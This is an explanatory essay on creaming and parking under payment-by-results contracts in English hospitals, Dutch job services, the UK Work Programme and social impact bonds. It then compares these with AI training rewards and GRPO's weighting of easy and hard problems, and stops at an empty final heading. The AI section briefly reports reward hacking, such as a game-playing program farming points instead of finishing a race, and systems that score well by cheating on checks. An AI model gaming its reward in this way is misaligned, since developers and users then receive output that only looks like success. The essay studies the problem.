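# Payment by Results: Creaming and Parking in Public Services and in AI

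## How payment by results works, and its early use in English hospitals and Dutch job services

Payment by results is a way of buying services that ties a provider's income to measured results instead of its costs or effort. The buyer is usually a public body, and the provider may be a hospital, a charity or a company. A job-placement firm, for example, might earn a fee for each unemployed client who starts work, and nothing for the interviews and courses it provides. An outcome contract is an agreement in which some or all of the payment depends on an agreed outcome, such as a job kept for six months. Governments have bought hospital care and employment services on terms like these for decades, and the training of AI systems and the pricing of some AI services now use a similar structure.

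Payment by results appeals to buyers because they can leave the method to the provider and pay only for success. But one client would have found work within a month without help, while another has been out of work for ten years. The result that would have occurred without the provider's help is called the baseline, and a fee for every job also pays for these baseline jobs. No record can show whether the provider's help made the difference for a single person, because that person either got the help or did not. Evaluators have to estimate the baseline from groups of similar people.

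Creaming means favouring the cases most likely to earn a payment, at intake or when sharing out effort. Parking means accepting a case but giving it little or no service because a payment is unlikely. A provider can also manipulate the measure without changing how it treats people, for instance by choosing when to record a result.

These behaviours can occur separately, as shown by American examples that Koning and Heinrich (2013) take from earlier research in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*. In Chicago, where officials judged schools against a proficiency standard in tests, teachers concentrated on "bubble kids" close to the pass mark, and pupils far below or far above it lost out. The schools moved their effort to where it could change a result, but they did not pick their pupils. Local agencies in the federal job-training programme of 1982 raised their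 measured performance by changing when clients formally left. In bad years they delayed the exit of clients who were doing poorly, and in good years, when they were confident of reaching the threshold for an award, they let more of those clients go.

### Three clients and one price

Suppose a buyer pays £4,000 for each client who finds a job, and a provider has three clients: Anna, Ben and Carol.

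| | Anna | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job without help | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Chance added by help | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Cost of help | £100 | £400 | £1,000 |
| Expected extra income from help | £200 | £800 | £320 |
| Cost of help per extra job | £2,000 | £2,000 | £12,500 |

Once the provider has accepted all three, the baseline no longer affects whom it helps, because helping doesn't change that part of its income. Helping someone is profitable when the price times the gain exceeds the cost. This is true for Anna (£200 against £100) and Ben (£800 against £400). Helping Carol would bring in £320 and cost £1,000, so the provider parks her. It would help her only at a price above £12,500, which is £1,000 divided by 0.08.

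A provider deciding whom to accept makes a different calculation, using each client's total chance of a job, including the baseline. Anna is worth 0.55 × £4,000 less £100, or £2,100. Ben is worth £1,200. Carol is worth £80 if parked, so any provider free to refuse her will do so if the paperwork costs more than that. Anna is the most profitable client to sign up although help does least for her, because £2,000 of her £2,100 comes from her baseline chance of a job. If a provider has room for only one of the two and takes Anna over Ben, it earns £900 more and produces 0.15 fewer jobs on average. The buyer expects to pay £2,200 for Anna and get 0.05 extra jobs, which is £44,000 per extra job.

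On these numbers, creaming at intake is simply waste, but parking is harder to condemn. The £12,500 that would produce one extra job among people like Carol would produce more than six among people like Anna and Ben. If the buyer wants only the most jobs per pound and values an extra job at £4,000, the provider has made the same choice the buyer would have. Parking is a failure if the buyer also wanted something else, such as a minimum service for everyone, or if it values a job for Carol more than a job for Anna. The buyer cannot convey either preference through a single price. It can set a higher price for harder groups, as the UK's Work Programme later did, but then someone has to sort Carol into the right group beforehand.

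Economists worked out the general theory in the 1990s. In *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping* (1998), Randall Ellis studied health providers that receive a fixed price for patients of differing severity. These providers have reason to give too much service to mild cases (Ellis's narrower use of "creaming"), give too little to severe ones ("skimping", close to what job services call parking), and avoid the most severe altogether ("dumping"). In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. Strong incentives for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so the best contract may have weak incentives or none, even where good measures exist for part of the job.

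### The English hospital tariff

In 2003, England's National Health Service (NHS) began paying hospitals a fixed price per patient treated, under a system it called "payment by results". As the hospitals' membership body, NHS Providers, points out, "results" meant the volume of activity, not health outcomes. A hospital therefore earned the same for a hip replacement whether or not the patient walked well afterwards.

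The system sorts each hospital stay into a healthcare resource group, a class of cases with roughly similar costs, using the diagnosis, the procedure and sometimes the patient's age. Officials set one national price for each group, based on past average costs. Before this, most hospital income came from block contracts, which were budgets agreed in advance, and a hospital with high costs could argue for more. *Using National Tariffs to Pay for Hospital Care* (2011), from the University of Aberdeen's health economics unit (HERU), explains that such a budget gives a hospital reason to hold down its total spending but no reason to treat more people. With a fixed price per case, a hospital keeps whatever it saves on each patient and gains from each extra patient who costs less than the price.

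A hospital can lower its cost per patient by working more efficiently, by giving each patient less care, or by choosing patients who need less. Hospitals that choose patients this way are selecting on expected cost, because they are nearly sure of being paid for each patient, whereas a job-placement firm may not earn a fee at all.

The first large evaluation, *Has payment by results affected the way that English hospitals provide care?* (Farrar, Yi and colleagues, 2009), made use of the tariff's staggered start. Foundation trusts, hospital organisations to which the government had given more autonomy for good performance, moved to the tariff for most of their work in 2004/5. Other English trusts followed in 2005/6 for most planned admissions, and Scotland stayed out. The researchers took each group's year-to-year change and subtracted the change in a group still outside the tariff, a method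 known as difference-in-differences. This removes fixed differences between hospitals, but not the effect of any other policy that arrived in one place at the same time.

In 2004/5, the average stay in foundation trusts was a little over six days, and it fell by 0.08 of a day more than in Scotland. After two years the difference was 0.18 of a day. In the other trusts, the average stay for planned patients fell by 0.03 of a day more than in Scotland in 2005/6. In the one-year comparisons, the share of planned patients who went home the same day rose 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points faster under the tariff. Patient numbers also grew faster than in Scotland, by 1.33 percentage points in foundation trusts and 2.57 in the others.

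Yet when Farrar and colleagues compared foundation trusts with English trusts not yet on the tariff, the extra growth in patient numbers disappeared, and length of stay had fallen slightly less in the foundation trusts. At the time, England was pushing hospitals towards a six-month limit on waiting, while Scotland had a nine-month limit and weaker penalties. That campaign probably caused some of the growth in patient numbers. The evidence for the fall in length of stay is somewhat stronger, though the fall was small.

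They measured quality by deaths in hospital, deaths within 30 days of surgery, and emergency readmissions after hip fracture. Only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, and it was favourable, with fewer hospital deaths in foundation trusts after two years. The feared damage did not appear in these figures, but they are crude measures. A patient who went home too early and recovered slowly would not show up in them.

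Hospitals were still adjusting in those years, and most had temporary protection against losses. Aragón, Chalkley and Kreif (2022), in *The long-run effects of diagnosis related group payment*, used 15 years of records and found a larger reduction in length of stay, which grew over time. Two of their methods put the reduction in planned stays in 2013 at 0.7 to 1.4 days, or 35% to 70% of the 2002 average, and a third put it at 0.4 of a day (quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of the DRG system on hospital length of stay*, 2022). For emergencies the range was 1.4 to 3 days, or 14% to 30%. Every method shows a reduction, but its size varies widely between them. The estimates also assume that English and Scottish hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend for a decade, which is hard to be sure of over so long a period.

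Hospitals do not automatically respond to financial incentives, as was clear from a later change to the tariff. For planned operations, the price had been the same whether or not the patient stayed overnight, although same-day treatment was nearly always cheaper. Hospitals could keep the difference, yet they used same-day treatment much less than medical associations recommended. From 2010 the government added a bonus for same-day treatment, worth between 8% and 66% of the overnight price and eventually covering 32 conditions. Gaughan, Gutacker and colleagues (2019), in *Paying for Efficiency*, found that same-day rates rose by 5 percentage points for planned conditions and 1 point for emergencies. The effect on individual planned conditions ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 22. Across all 32 conditions, it was positive and statistically significant in only 14. This may be partly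 because NHS hospital doctors earn salaries and take no share of a hospital's surplus. They may also doubt that same-day care is safe, and the hospital may lack the space for it.

### Who treated the healthier patients

Farrar and colleagues did not test whether hospitals were choosing patients who were cheaper to treat, and a shift towards healthier patients within a price group would have looked like efficiency in their figures. Most of the measured evidence of selection comes from Independent Sector Treatment Centres, private units that the government brought in from 2002 to perform routine planned surgery on NHS patients.

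Street, Sivey and colleagues (2010), in *Are English treatment centres treating less complex patients?*, compared more than 3.3 million patients within 29 price groups. Patients in ordinary hospitals had more diagnoses, underwent more procedures and came more often from deprived areas than patients in treatment centres. Mason, Street and Verzulli (2010), in *Private sector treatment centres are treating less*, found a similar pattern for private providers across the 30 largest groups, though the data were incomplete, as 36% of the private providers' patients had no diagnosis on record, compared with less than 1% of NHS patients. Both teams concluded that if complexity raises costs, paying both kinds of provider the same price is unfair to the hospitals.

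*Does Competition from Private Surgical Centres Improve Public Hospitals' Performance?* (Cooper, Gibbons and Skellern, 2016) examines how NHS hospitals changed after a private surgical centre opened nearby. The hospitals cut the wait between admission and operation for hip and knee patients by 16%. The patients they treated were also sicker on average, scoring 12% higher on a standard index of other illnesses, and stayed longer after the operation.

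*Outcomes of elective surgery undertaken in independent sector treatment centres*, a 2011 audit by Chard, Kuczawski and colleagues, found that patients at the treatment centres were only slightly healthier and better off than patients at NHS hospitals. Before surgery, the two groups of joint-replacement patients differed by less than one point on a 48-point scale of pain and disability, and the audit team thought this lessened the concern about "cherry picking". But that scale measures the state of the hip or knee, and an operation is more often made expensive by the rest of the patient's health. The audit was missing too much data on patients' fitness for surgery to settle that question. Cooper and colleagues cite national figures from 2010 in which about 20% of joint-replacement patients at NHS hospitals fell into the less fit grades, against 6% to 8% at the private centres.

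So the centres did select healthier patients, but this is poor evidence about the tariff itself, because their contracts allowed them to refuse sicker patients on the ground that they had no intensive care. Even a centre with no price incentive would have had a healthier intake under those rules. The first wave of centres also had guaranteed payments for a set number of operations, at prices averaging 11% above what NHS providers received.

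According to The King's Fund's *Payment by Results*, the tariff grew within a decade from 15 procedures to about 1,300 types of activity, worth some £29 billion a year, or around a quarter of the English NHS budget. Blended payments, which combine lump sums with prices for activity, then gradually replaced it, until emergency funding during the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them. In 2026 NHS England sets the rules through the NHS Payment Scheme, which the Health and Care Act 2022 requires and which includes a price per treatment as one of several payment methods.

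### Dutch job contracts, 2002 to 2005

Dutch job services are closer to the case of Anna, Ben and Carol, because there the provider could earn nothing. The national benefit administration hired private firms to find work for unemployed and disabled people. Under the usual contract, a firm received about half its fee regardless of the outcome and half when the client got a job. In 2002 a new government announced that it would move to contracts that paid only on placement. The share of these contracts rose from almost none in 2002 to more than half in 2005, so Koning and Heinrich could compare similar kinds of client under part payment and full payment by results, before and after the change. Their data cover some 244,000 clients in about 8,500 groups.

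Several features of the system restrained creaming from the start. The administration sorted clients into 18 broad types, such as older workers or disabled people with good prospects, and firms bid for a group without knowing who would be in it. They could send back clients they judged unsuitable, but doing so often hurt their chances of another contract. The administration also kept full payment by results mainly for the easier types. It covered 63% of the unemployed clients with good prospects and none of those with bad prospects or over 50.

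Firms sent back about 2% of clients overall. Full payment by results raised that share by an estimated 0.57 percentage points, or roughly one extra client for every eight groups of average size, but the increase was not statistically significant. It was significant in groups of fewer than 50 clients, at 1.18 points, but not in larger groups, at 0.42 points. In the small groups, the share of clients who never started for other reasons also rose, by 5 points. Some of these clients had already found work, but Koning and Heinrich suspect that firms may have discouraged others from turning up.

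Koning and Heinrich attribute the effect of group size to risk. If every client has a one-in-three chance of finding a job, the share placed will typically fall within 5 percentage points of the average in a group of 100, but only within 15 points in a group of 10. A firm that has paid for everyone's training can therefore lose a lot of money on a small group through bad luck alone. This explanation is plausible, but the small groups were also more often groups of disabled clients, who cost more to help, and the data do not cleanly separate the two explanations.

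Parking was harder to detect, since nobody had recorded how much attention each client received. Koning and Heinrich reasoned that if firms concentrated on the easy clients, those clients would find work sooner, while the hard ones would take as long as before or longer. They therefore compared how long successful clients had taken to find a job under each type of contract, correcting for the effect that a higher placement rate has on that average. Across all clients there was no sign of parking. Among disabled clients, those who found work did so about 19% faster under full payment by results, a difference far larger than the correction could explain, but the share who found work did not clearly rise. This pattern is what parking would produce, but the evidence is indirect because the test measures only how quickly successful clients found work, not what happened to the others. Most of the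 disabled clients on these contracts also came from the type with good job prospects, so the test provides little evidence about people in Carol's position, whom the administration had mostly kept out of such contracts.

The contracts raised job placements by 2.1 percentage points, against an average of about 34%. All of the gain came in jobs with contracts of six to twelve months. Placements in longer jobs did not increase, and among disabled clients they may have fallen by about 2 points. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's account well enough, since the firms were paid for placements and produced more of them. Koning and Heinrich could not tell from their data whether the short jobs led to longer ones.

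In 2007 the Dutch benefit administration took the clients with relatively good prospects back in-house and left those who were harder to place to private firms. Koning and Heinrich thought this might conflict with their results, since paying firms for placements had done some good among the easier clients, while its side effects had appeared among the harder ones. They suggested that it would have been better to put less of the firms' income at risk for difficult clients, or to adjust the performance expected of each firm to its mix of clients.

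## The Work Programme and social impact bonds

In 2011 the UK government applied payment by results to job services on a far larger scale than the Dutch had. The Work Programme took 1.95 million referrals, mostly of long-term unemployed people, before it closed to new clients in March 2017. Kay and Marlow (2020), in *The Work Programme*, put its cost at about £2.9 billion. The Department for Work and Pensions divided Great Britain into 18 areas and hired two or three main contractors in each, most of them private companies. Contractors had two years with each client, could use almost any method, and could do the work themselves or subcontract it.

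Most of the money depended on lasting jobs. A contractor earned its main fee once a client had been in work and off benefits for 13 or 26 weeks, depending on the type of client. It then earned a smaller fee for every further four weeks, up to a limit. Sign-up fees accounted for about a fifth of total spending, but they ended in 2014.

The job fees also covered jobs that clients would have found without the programme. Before it began, the department expected 28% of clients to find work without the programme and 36% with it, according to *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. On those figures, nearly four in five of the jobs the department paid for would have happened anyway. The 28% estimate proved too high because the department had misjudged the state of the economy.

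Jobcentres assigned each client at random to one of the contractors in the area. This stopped contractors from picking the most profitable clients at intake. It also gave rival contractors a similar mix of clients, so the Department for Work and Pensions could compare their results fairly and send more clients to the better performer. But after intake, a contractor could still see one client every week and leave another alone for months. Main contractors may also have selected clients when deciding whom to pass to subcontractors. In the department's *Work Programme evaluation* (2014), a few subcontractors suspected that main contractors were keeping the more promising disabled clients and passing on only those they did not expect to place.

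The department relied mainly on price to discourage parking. It sorted clients into nine payment groups, later ten, and paid providers more for getting people into work from the groups it considered harder to help. A client's group depended largely on which benefit they claimed. Providers generally earned more for jobs found for people on Employment and Support Allowance, the benefit for those whose illness or disability limits their work, than for people on Jobseeker's Allowance. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) quotes the employment minister of the time, Chris Grayling, who accepted that clients would vary within each group but thought the prices sensible "as a broad average".

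The contractors had also promised minimum standards of service, but each had written its own. The department struggled to monitor the resulting 212 standards, and in 2013 it introduced 14 common measures of quality.

### Who got the help

The first official evaluation, in 2012, concluded that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime". Carter and Whitworth quote this alongside a subcontractor's account, given to another research team, of how some providers sorted clients by colour on their first day. Green clients had an expected start date for a job and came in once or twice a week, while amber clients were due at least once a fortnight. Red clients might get one phone call a month. The subcontractor said that parking was "happening", although people avoided the word because it was politically incorrect.

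Two years later, the Department for Work and Pensions evaluation found that the higher prices had made little difference to how providers shared out their help. In its 2014 survey of 150 subcontractors, which allowed more than one answer, 43% said they gave priority to the clients most likely to find work, and only 7% to clients who brought a high fee. But 40% said they gave priority to people with the greatest needs, up from 28% the year before. In interviews, some providers acknowledged taking a "light touch" with the people furthest from work. Some subcontractors said they did this reluctantly, because the main contractor was pressing them to meet job targets.

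The prices had so little effect for practical reasons. Some advisers did not know which payment group a client belonged to, so they could not discriminate by group, but a higher fee could not influence them either. Managers found the mixture of groups and payment terms too complicated to plan around. The fee was also too low for many disabled clients, and 62% of subcontractors said it did not cover the cost of helping new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance.

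Help for disabled clients increased between 2012 and 2014. Providers attributed this partly to the growing number of such clients, which made specialist services affordable, and partly to pressure from the department, which had set minimum job targets for three of the payment groups. Clients in the other groups may have received less help as a result.

The National Audit Office reported that, among people who had completed the programme by March 2014, 27% of Jobseeker's Allowance claimants aged 25 and over had found lasting work, compared with 11% of Employment and Support Allowance claimants. People with serious health problems find fewer jobs however well a provider treats them, so this gap alone is not evidence of parking. However, the department had allowed for this and still expected 22% of the second group to find work, a figure it later cut to 13%.

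### Pricing by predicted difficulty

Interviews and surveys of providers cannot show how many clients they parked. Carter and Whitworth instead tried to measure how strong the temptation to park was. From a large UK household survey, they selected people whose circumstances would have put them in one of four payment groups, which together covered about 90% of referrals. Of the 528 people they could follow for about a year, 18% found work that lasted long enough to have earned a contractor its main fee. Carter and Whitworth then built a statistical model to predict each person's chance of finding such work from characteristics such as health and first language.

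Nearly all the variation in people's chances of finding lasting work lay within the payment groups, so knowing someone's group was almost no help in predicting whether they would find it. Carter and Whitworth ranked the 528 people by predicted chance and divided them into tenths. About 37% of the top tenth had found lasting work, compared with under 2% of the bottom tenth, or at most one person out of about fifty.

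The study measured providers' incentives, not their behaviour. The 528 were survey respondents, not Work Programme clients, and the survey did not record how any contractor treated them. Carter and Whitworth also tested their model on the same people they had built it from, which usually makes predictions look more accurate than they are. As with Anna, Ben and Carol, a low chance of work does not by itself make an accepted client unprofitable to help. People in the bottom tenth probably cost more to help, as Carter and Whitworth assume, but the study's data do not include costs or the effect of help.

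Carter and Whitworth proposed setting prices by clients' predicted difficulty instead of by benefit type. In the purest version, each client would have an individual price that rose as their predicted chance of finding work fell, while the total budget stayed the same. Because predictions for individuals are often wrong, Carter and Whitworth preferred three broad bands. The three tenths of clients with the best predicted chances might carry a low price, the next three tenths a medium price and the remaining four tenths a high one. Australia had been paying for jobseekers in four streams on a similar basis since 2009.

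Under such pricing, the buyer would have to offer more than 18 times as much for a client with a 2% chance of a job as for one with a 37% chance to make the expected fees equal. Broad price bands avoid such extremes, but they leave some easy and some hard cases at the same price, which was the original problem. Carter and Whitworth also note that Australia's system had trouble with parking, people placed in the wrong stream, and gaming by providers. They saw better pricing as one of several reforms, along with firmer minimum standards and perhaps payments for progress short of a job.

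### The programme's effect on employment

For years nobody had a good estimate of whether the Work Programme increased employment, because it had started everywhere at once and left no comparison group. Its closure created a comparison group. Kay and Marlow, two analysts at the department, compared people aged 25 and over who reached 12 months on unemployment benefits in the first three months of 2017, just before referrals ended, with those who reached the same point in the next three months, when it was too late to join.

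Over the following two years, the earlier group spent an average of 17 more days in work and off benefits. Only 38% of that group had actually joined the programme. If they accounted for the whole difference, each participant gained about 46 days in work. The Exchequer got back an estimated £1.50 for every £1 spent, with a range of £1.00 to £2.01. Kay and Marlow also compared neighbouring periods in which the programme had not changed, and found differences equivalent to as much as 16 days per participant. The 46-day estimate is therefore approximate, but ordinary changes in the job market are unlikely to explain all of the gain.

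That is a good return by the standards of job programmes. However, the estimate covers only one payment group, which made up 42% of all referrals and did not include people on Employment and Support Allowance. It also covers only the end of the programme, when monthly referrals were far below their early peak. Even within this group, the average does not show how providers shared out the benefit. If half the participants had gained 92 days and the other half had received an occasional phone call and gained nothing, the average would still have been 46 days. The estimate therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence of parking. It also can't separate the effect of payment by results from the effect of the extra help, because it compares the programme with ordinary Jobcentre support and not with the same service under a different contract.

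### The Peterborough prison bond

Kay and Marlow's comparison came years after the department had agreed what it would pay for. The Ministry of Justice wrote a comparison into the contract for a scheme at Peterborough prison that began in 2010. The scheme was the first social impact bond, an outcome contract in which investors fund the service upfront and the buyer repays them, usually with a return, if the service achieves the agreed outcome. This suits charities, which often cannot wait years for payment or absorb a loss. Social impact bonds are riskier than ordinary bonds because investors can lose everything they put in.

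The Peterborough service offered support to men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. The ministry counted new convictions among all the men released over a given period, including those who had refused help. It compared the total with that for a matched group of men from other prisons. The investors would receive an early payment if the first group of men had at least 10% fewer reconvictions than the comparison group.

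A provider on these terms gains nothing by seeking out men who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, because the comparison group contains men like them. It also cannot remove a difficult man from the results by ignoring him. Counting convictions rather than the number of men convicted gave the provider more reason to help men who offended often. If the ministry had paid for each man who avoided conviction, a man who would normally be convicted six times in a year would have been a poor prospect. Under the Peterborough contract, helping him get down to three convictions counted for as much as saving three other men from one conviction each. The provider still had reason to spend its money where it would prevent the most convictions per pound, so a man who was very expensive to help could lose out.

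The National Audit Office reported that reconvictions in the first group of men were 8.4% lower than in the comparison group, which was not enough for the early payment. The final evaluation, by Anders and Dorsett in 2017, put the reduction at 9.7% in the second group and 9% across both. The overall reduction passed the 7.5% threshold for the whole scheme, and the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. The matching relied on official records, so the men in the scheme may have differed from the comparison group in ways that weren't recorded, but this is still much better evidence than a count of successes would have been.

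A parallel scheme at Doncaster prison used a simpler test. The ministry put 10% of the annual value of the operator's contract at risk and compared the share of men reconvicted with the prison's figure for 2009. The share fell by 5.7 percentage points in the first group, beating the target of 5. The National Audit Office rates this kind of comparison as weak, because the share might have changed without the scheme. In 2014, before the pilots had finished, the ministry replaced them with a national programme.

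The National Audit Office thought contracts that pay only for results above the baseline were ideal for the buyer in principle, but warned that the baseline is hard to estimate and that providers would probably not bid on such terms. Bidders could be scarce even without that condition. In 2012, five of six potential providers withdrew from the competition for a pilot at Leeds prison, which they considered unworkable. The Office's 2015 review found little evidence on whether payment by results worked better than other ways of buying services, and nobody in central government was collecting any systematically.

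### Later social impact bonds

More than 290 impact bonds have followed worldwide, many of them with much looser tests than Peterborough's. *Why is impact measurement abandoned in practice?* (Hevenstone, Fraser and colleagues, 2022) examines five that financed job programmes in Europe between 2013 and 2021. In all five, the people involved cited better evidence as a main reason for using a bond, but none of the contracts used a sound comparison.

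| Bond | People served | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: young people out of work and education | 69 | A fixed number of people placed |
| Switzerland: refugees | 241 | Fixed numbers taking part and finding work |
| UK: young people at risk of ending up out of work and education | 1,300 | A price for each outcome, such as a qualification or a job |
| Netherlands: young adults on benefits | 160 | Days on benefits, compared with a forecast from 40 years of records |
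| Netherlands: unemployed vocational workers | 33 | Days on benefits, compared with other local claimants |

The three contracts outside the Netherlands used no baseline. In Germany, investors would earn 1% a year if the provider placed 20 young people, and lose their whole investment if it placed 19. The provider stopped recruiting as soon as it reached the target. The Swiss authorities cancelled a planned randomised trial and enrolled the control group in the programme, which made the fixed targets easier to hit.

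The two Dutch contracts did use comparisons, but poor ones. In the first, an arithmetic mistake by the auditors may have guaranteed the maximum payment. In the second, the comparison group was more employable than the clients, and nobody adjusted for this, so the test was biased against the provider.

In interviews about the UK bond, front-line staff told Hevenstone and colleagues that they felt pressure to cream, by working with the young people likely to produce a payment, and to stop helping those who had already produced one. The study calls the second practice parking, although these were successful clients and not hard cases. Across the five bonds, politicians, officials and investors wanted to avoid a public failure, and many cared more about establishing the new form of finance than about measuring one project. The problem may be worse in other bonds, because most of the 39 that Hevenstone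 and colleagues approached declined, and those that agreed may have been unusually interested in evidence.

Education bonds show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Thorne and Dreux Frotté (2026), in *Education Impact Bonds*, examined 361 payment targets in 120 bonds and found that 86% were pass-or-fail tests, such as whether a pupil gained a qualification. Only 8% measured results across a whole group, often compared with a control group or an earlier baseline. Too little public information was available to classify the rest. Whole-group targets made up 35% of targets outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and 6% within it.

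Thorne and Dreux Frotté warn that pass-or-fail targets leave more room for creaming and parking than whole-group targets. But they studied the design of the contracts and did not test whether providers creamed or parked. The targets were not especially easy, as 71% of the bonds had at least one that depended on what pupils learned and not just on enrolment or attendance.

The UK has more of these education bonds than any other country, and many of them pay from a "rate card", a list of outcomes with a fixed price for each. One scheme paid £500 when a young person enrolled in education or training and £2,500 for a basic qualification. The UK government is still expanding this kind of funding, and in July 2025 it announced the Better Futures Fund, which is to put £500 million over ten years into outcome contracts for children and families. If those contracts use rate cards, they will also pay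 for results that would have happened anyway, unless the buyer accounts for these in the prices or the eligibility rules.

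## Rewards in AI training

Developers of AI systems also have to define what they want in terms that a person or a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Developers must define the reward in a form a computer can calculate, which is known as reward specification, and the reward they define may differ from what they want. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

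Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a faulty reward of this kind to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would fix the payment for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because drafters cannot foresee everything, some terms would take too much work to draft, and courts cannot verify whether others have been met. Rewards fall short for similar reasons. Designers overlook some situations, leave out cases that would take too much engineering to include, and cannot turn some of their aims into a reward a system can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

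Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and social norms supply the missing terms. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not mention rotten peas, but few people would think the buyer had to pay for them. An AI system trained only on its reward may have nothing comparable, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on building systems that can fill gaps as people do. They also noted that a human contractor has interests before signing, whereas an AI system's goal comes from its designer. In their view, a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from the designer's real aim.

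In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, apply the comparison to language models. In one of their examples, a model suggests an evening at a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden, breaking a norm that its reward didn't cover. They look to social norms, economics and law for ways to fill such gaps, but deliberately leave the technical details open. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 work as mostly conceptual, and instead treats the choice of a reward as an optimisation problem between a principal and an agent.

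Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalised the comparison using Holmström and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks. They proved that if an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, a system with limited resources will put too little into the others. The proof assumes that the system behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the evaluation score and the designer's real aims. The proof gives the direction of the distortion, but its size depends on the mixture, which someone would have to measure.

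These four works explicitly draw the analogy with contracts, and they are mainly about systems that score well without doing what the designer wanted, most plainly by cheating on the check. Creaming and parking are a different failure, because they can happen even when every recorded success is genuine. The evidence on how AI training treats easy and hard cases comes from technical papers about the training method, which were not written to compare it with payment by results.

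### How GRPO compares attempts

Many language models learn mathematics and programming from verifiable rewards, which they receive when an automatic check finds an answer correct. The check might compare a final answer with the known one, or run tests on a piece of code. The reward usually doesn't depend on the method, much as the Work Programme's job fees didn't depend on how providers got people into work.

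A widely used way of learning from these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each attempt a mark of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each mark, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the marks differ.
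4. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets a score of +1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every mark equals the average, so every score is zero and the rewards do not change the model.

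If the model's pass rate on a problem (the share of its attempts that succeed) is *p*, the chance that all eight attempts get the same mark is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight that give no update |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 98% | 85% |

If a model has a 2% pass rate on a problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls to 27% with 64 attempts, but this takes eight times as much compute as 8 attempts. More attempts don't help with a problem that the model never solves.

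*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. Other researchers had recorded 64 attempts at each problem by the model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of problems would give no update. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, so the groups that gave no update would come from both easy and hard problems.

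GRPO skips very easy problems as well as very hard ones, so it resembles the Chicago teachers who concentrated on pupils near the pass mark more than it resembles a job-placement firm that signs up Anna. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied test scores in Chicago after the city's school reforms of 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect there in 2002. Both reforms noticeably raised reading and mathematics scores for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest.

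The teachers had a reason to shift their effort, whereas the neglect under GRPO results from a subtraction in the algorithm and needs no motive. A model in training also cannot cream at intake, because developers choose its problems, and some deliberately filter out those that give no update. A parked client loses out, but skipping a problem matters only if the model ends up without an ability that somebody wanted it to have.

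### Two ways of measuring the weight

Researchers appear to disagree about which problems GRPO favours when a group contains both passes and fails. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *MCPO* that it gives the most weight to problems with a pass rate near 50%. Dr. GRPO is a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and its developers had found that GRPO gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems.

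Bay and Yearick's mathematics shows that both are right: GRPO gives a hard problem less weight than a middling one, but more weight per unit of improvement. In large groups, a problem's weight in the update is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its pass rate. This is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.22 at 5%, so the harder problem gets 44% as much weight. But its pass rate also responds more slowly to training. If the aim were simply to raise the average pass rate, with every percentage point counting equally, the weight would be proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and the harder problem would get only 19% as much.

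Dr. GRPO uses the second formula. Bay and Yearick compared it with GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 problems, with starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math and groups of eight. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the initially hardest quarter of problems was 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. A third method, DAPO, which discards groups with identical marks and draws replacements, was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many attempts. The simulation gave each problem a separate pass rate, so learning to solve one had no effect on the others. This is a serious simplification because a language model uses the same parameters for all problems.

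Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, found a further disadvantage for hard problems. Suppose the true pass rate is 2%. A group of eight attempts gives an update only if at least one passes, and then the measured pass rate is at least 12.5%. The problem looks easier than it is, so the successful attempt gets too little credit. With one pass in eight, its score is +2.6, whereas the true pass rate would give it +7. Easy problems look harder than they are, so wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues note that this bias exists only among groups with mixed marks. Across all groups, including those with identical marks, the measured pass rate is correct on average.

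### Training on easy or hard problems alone

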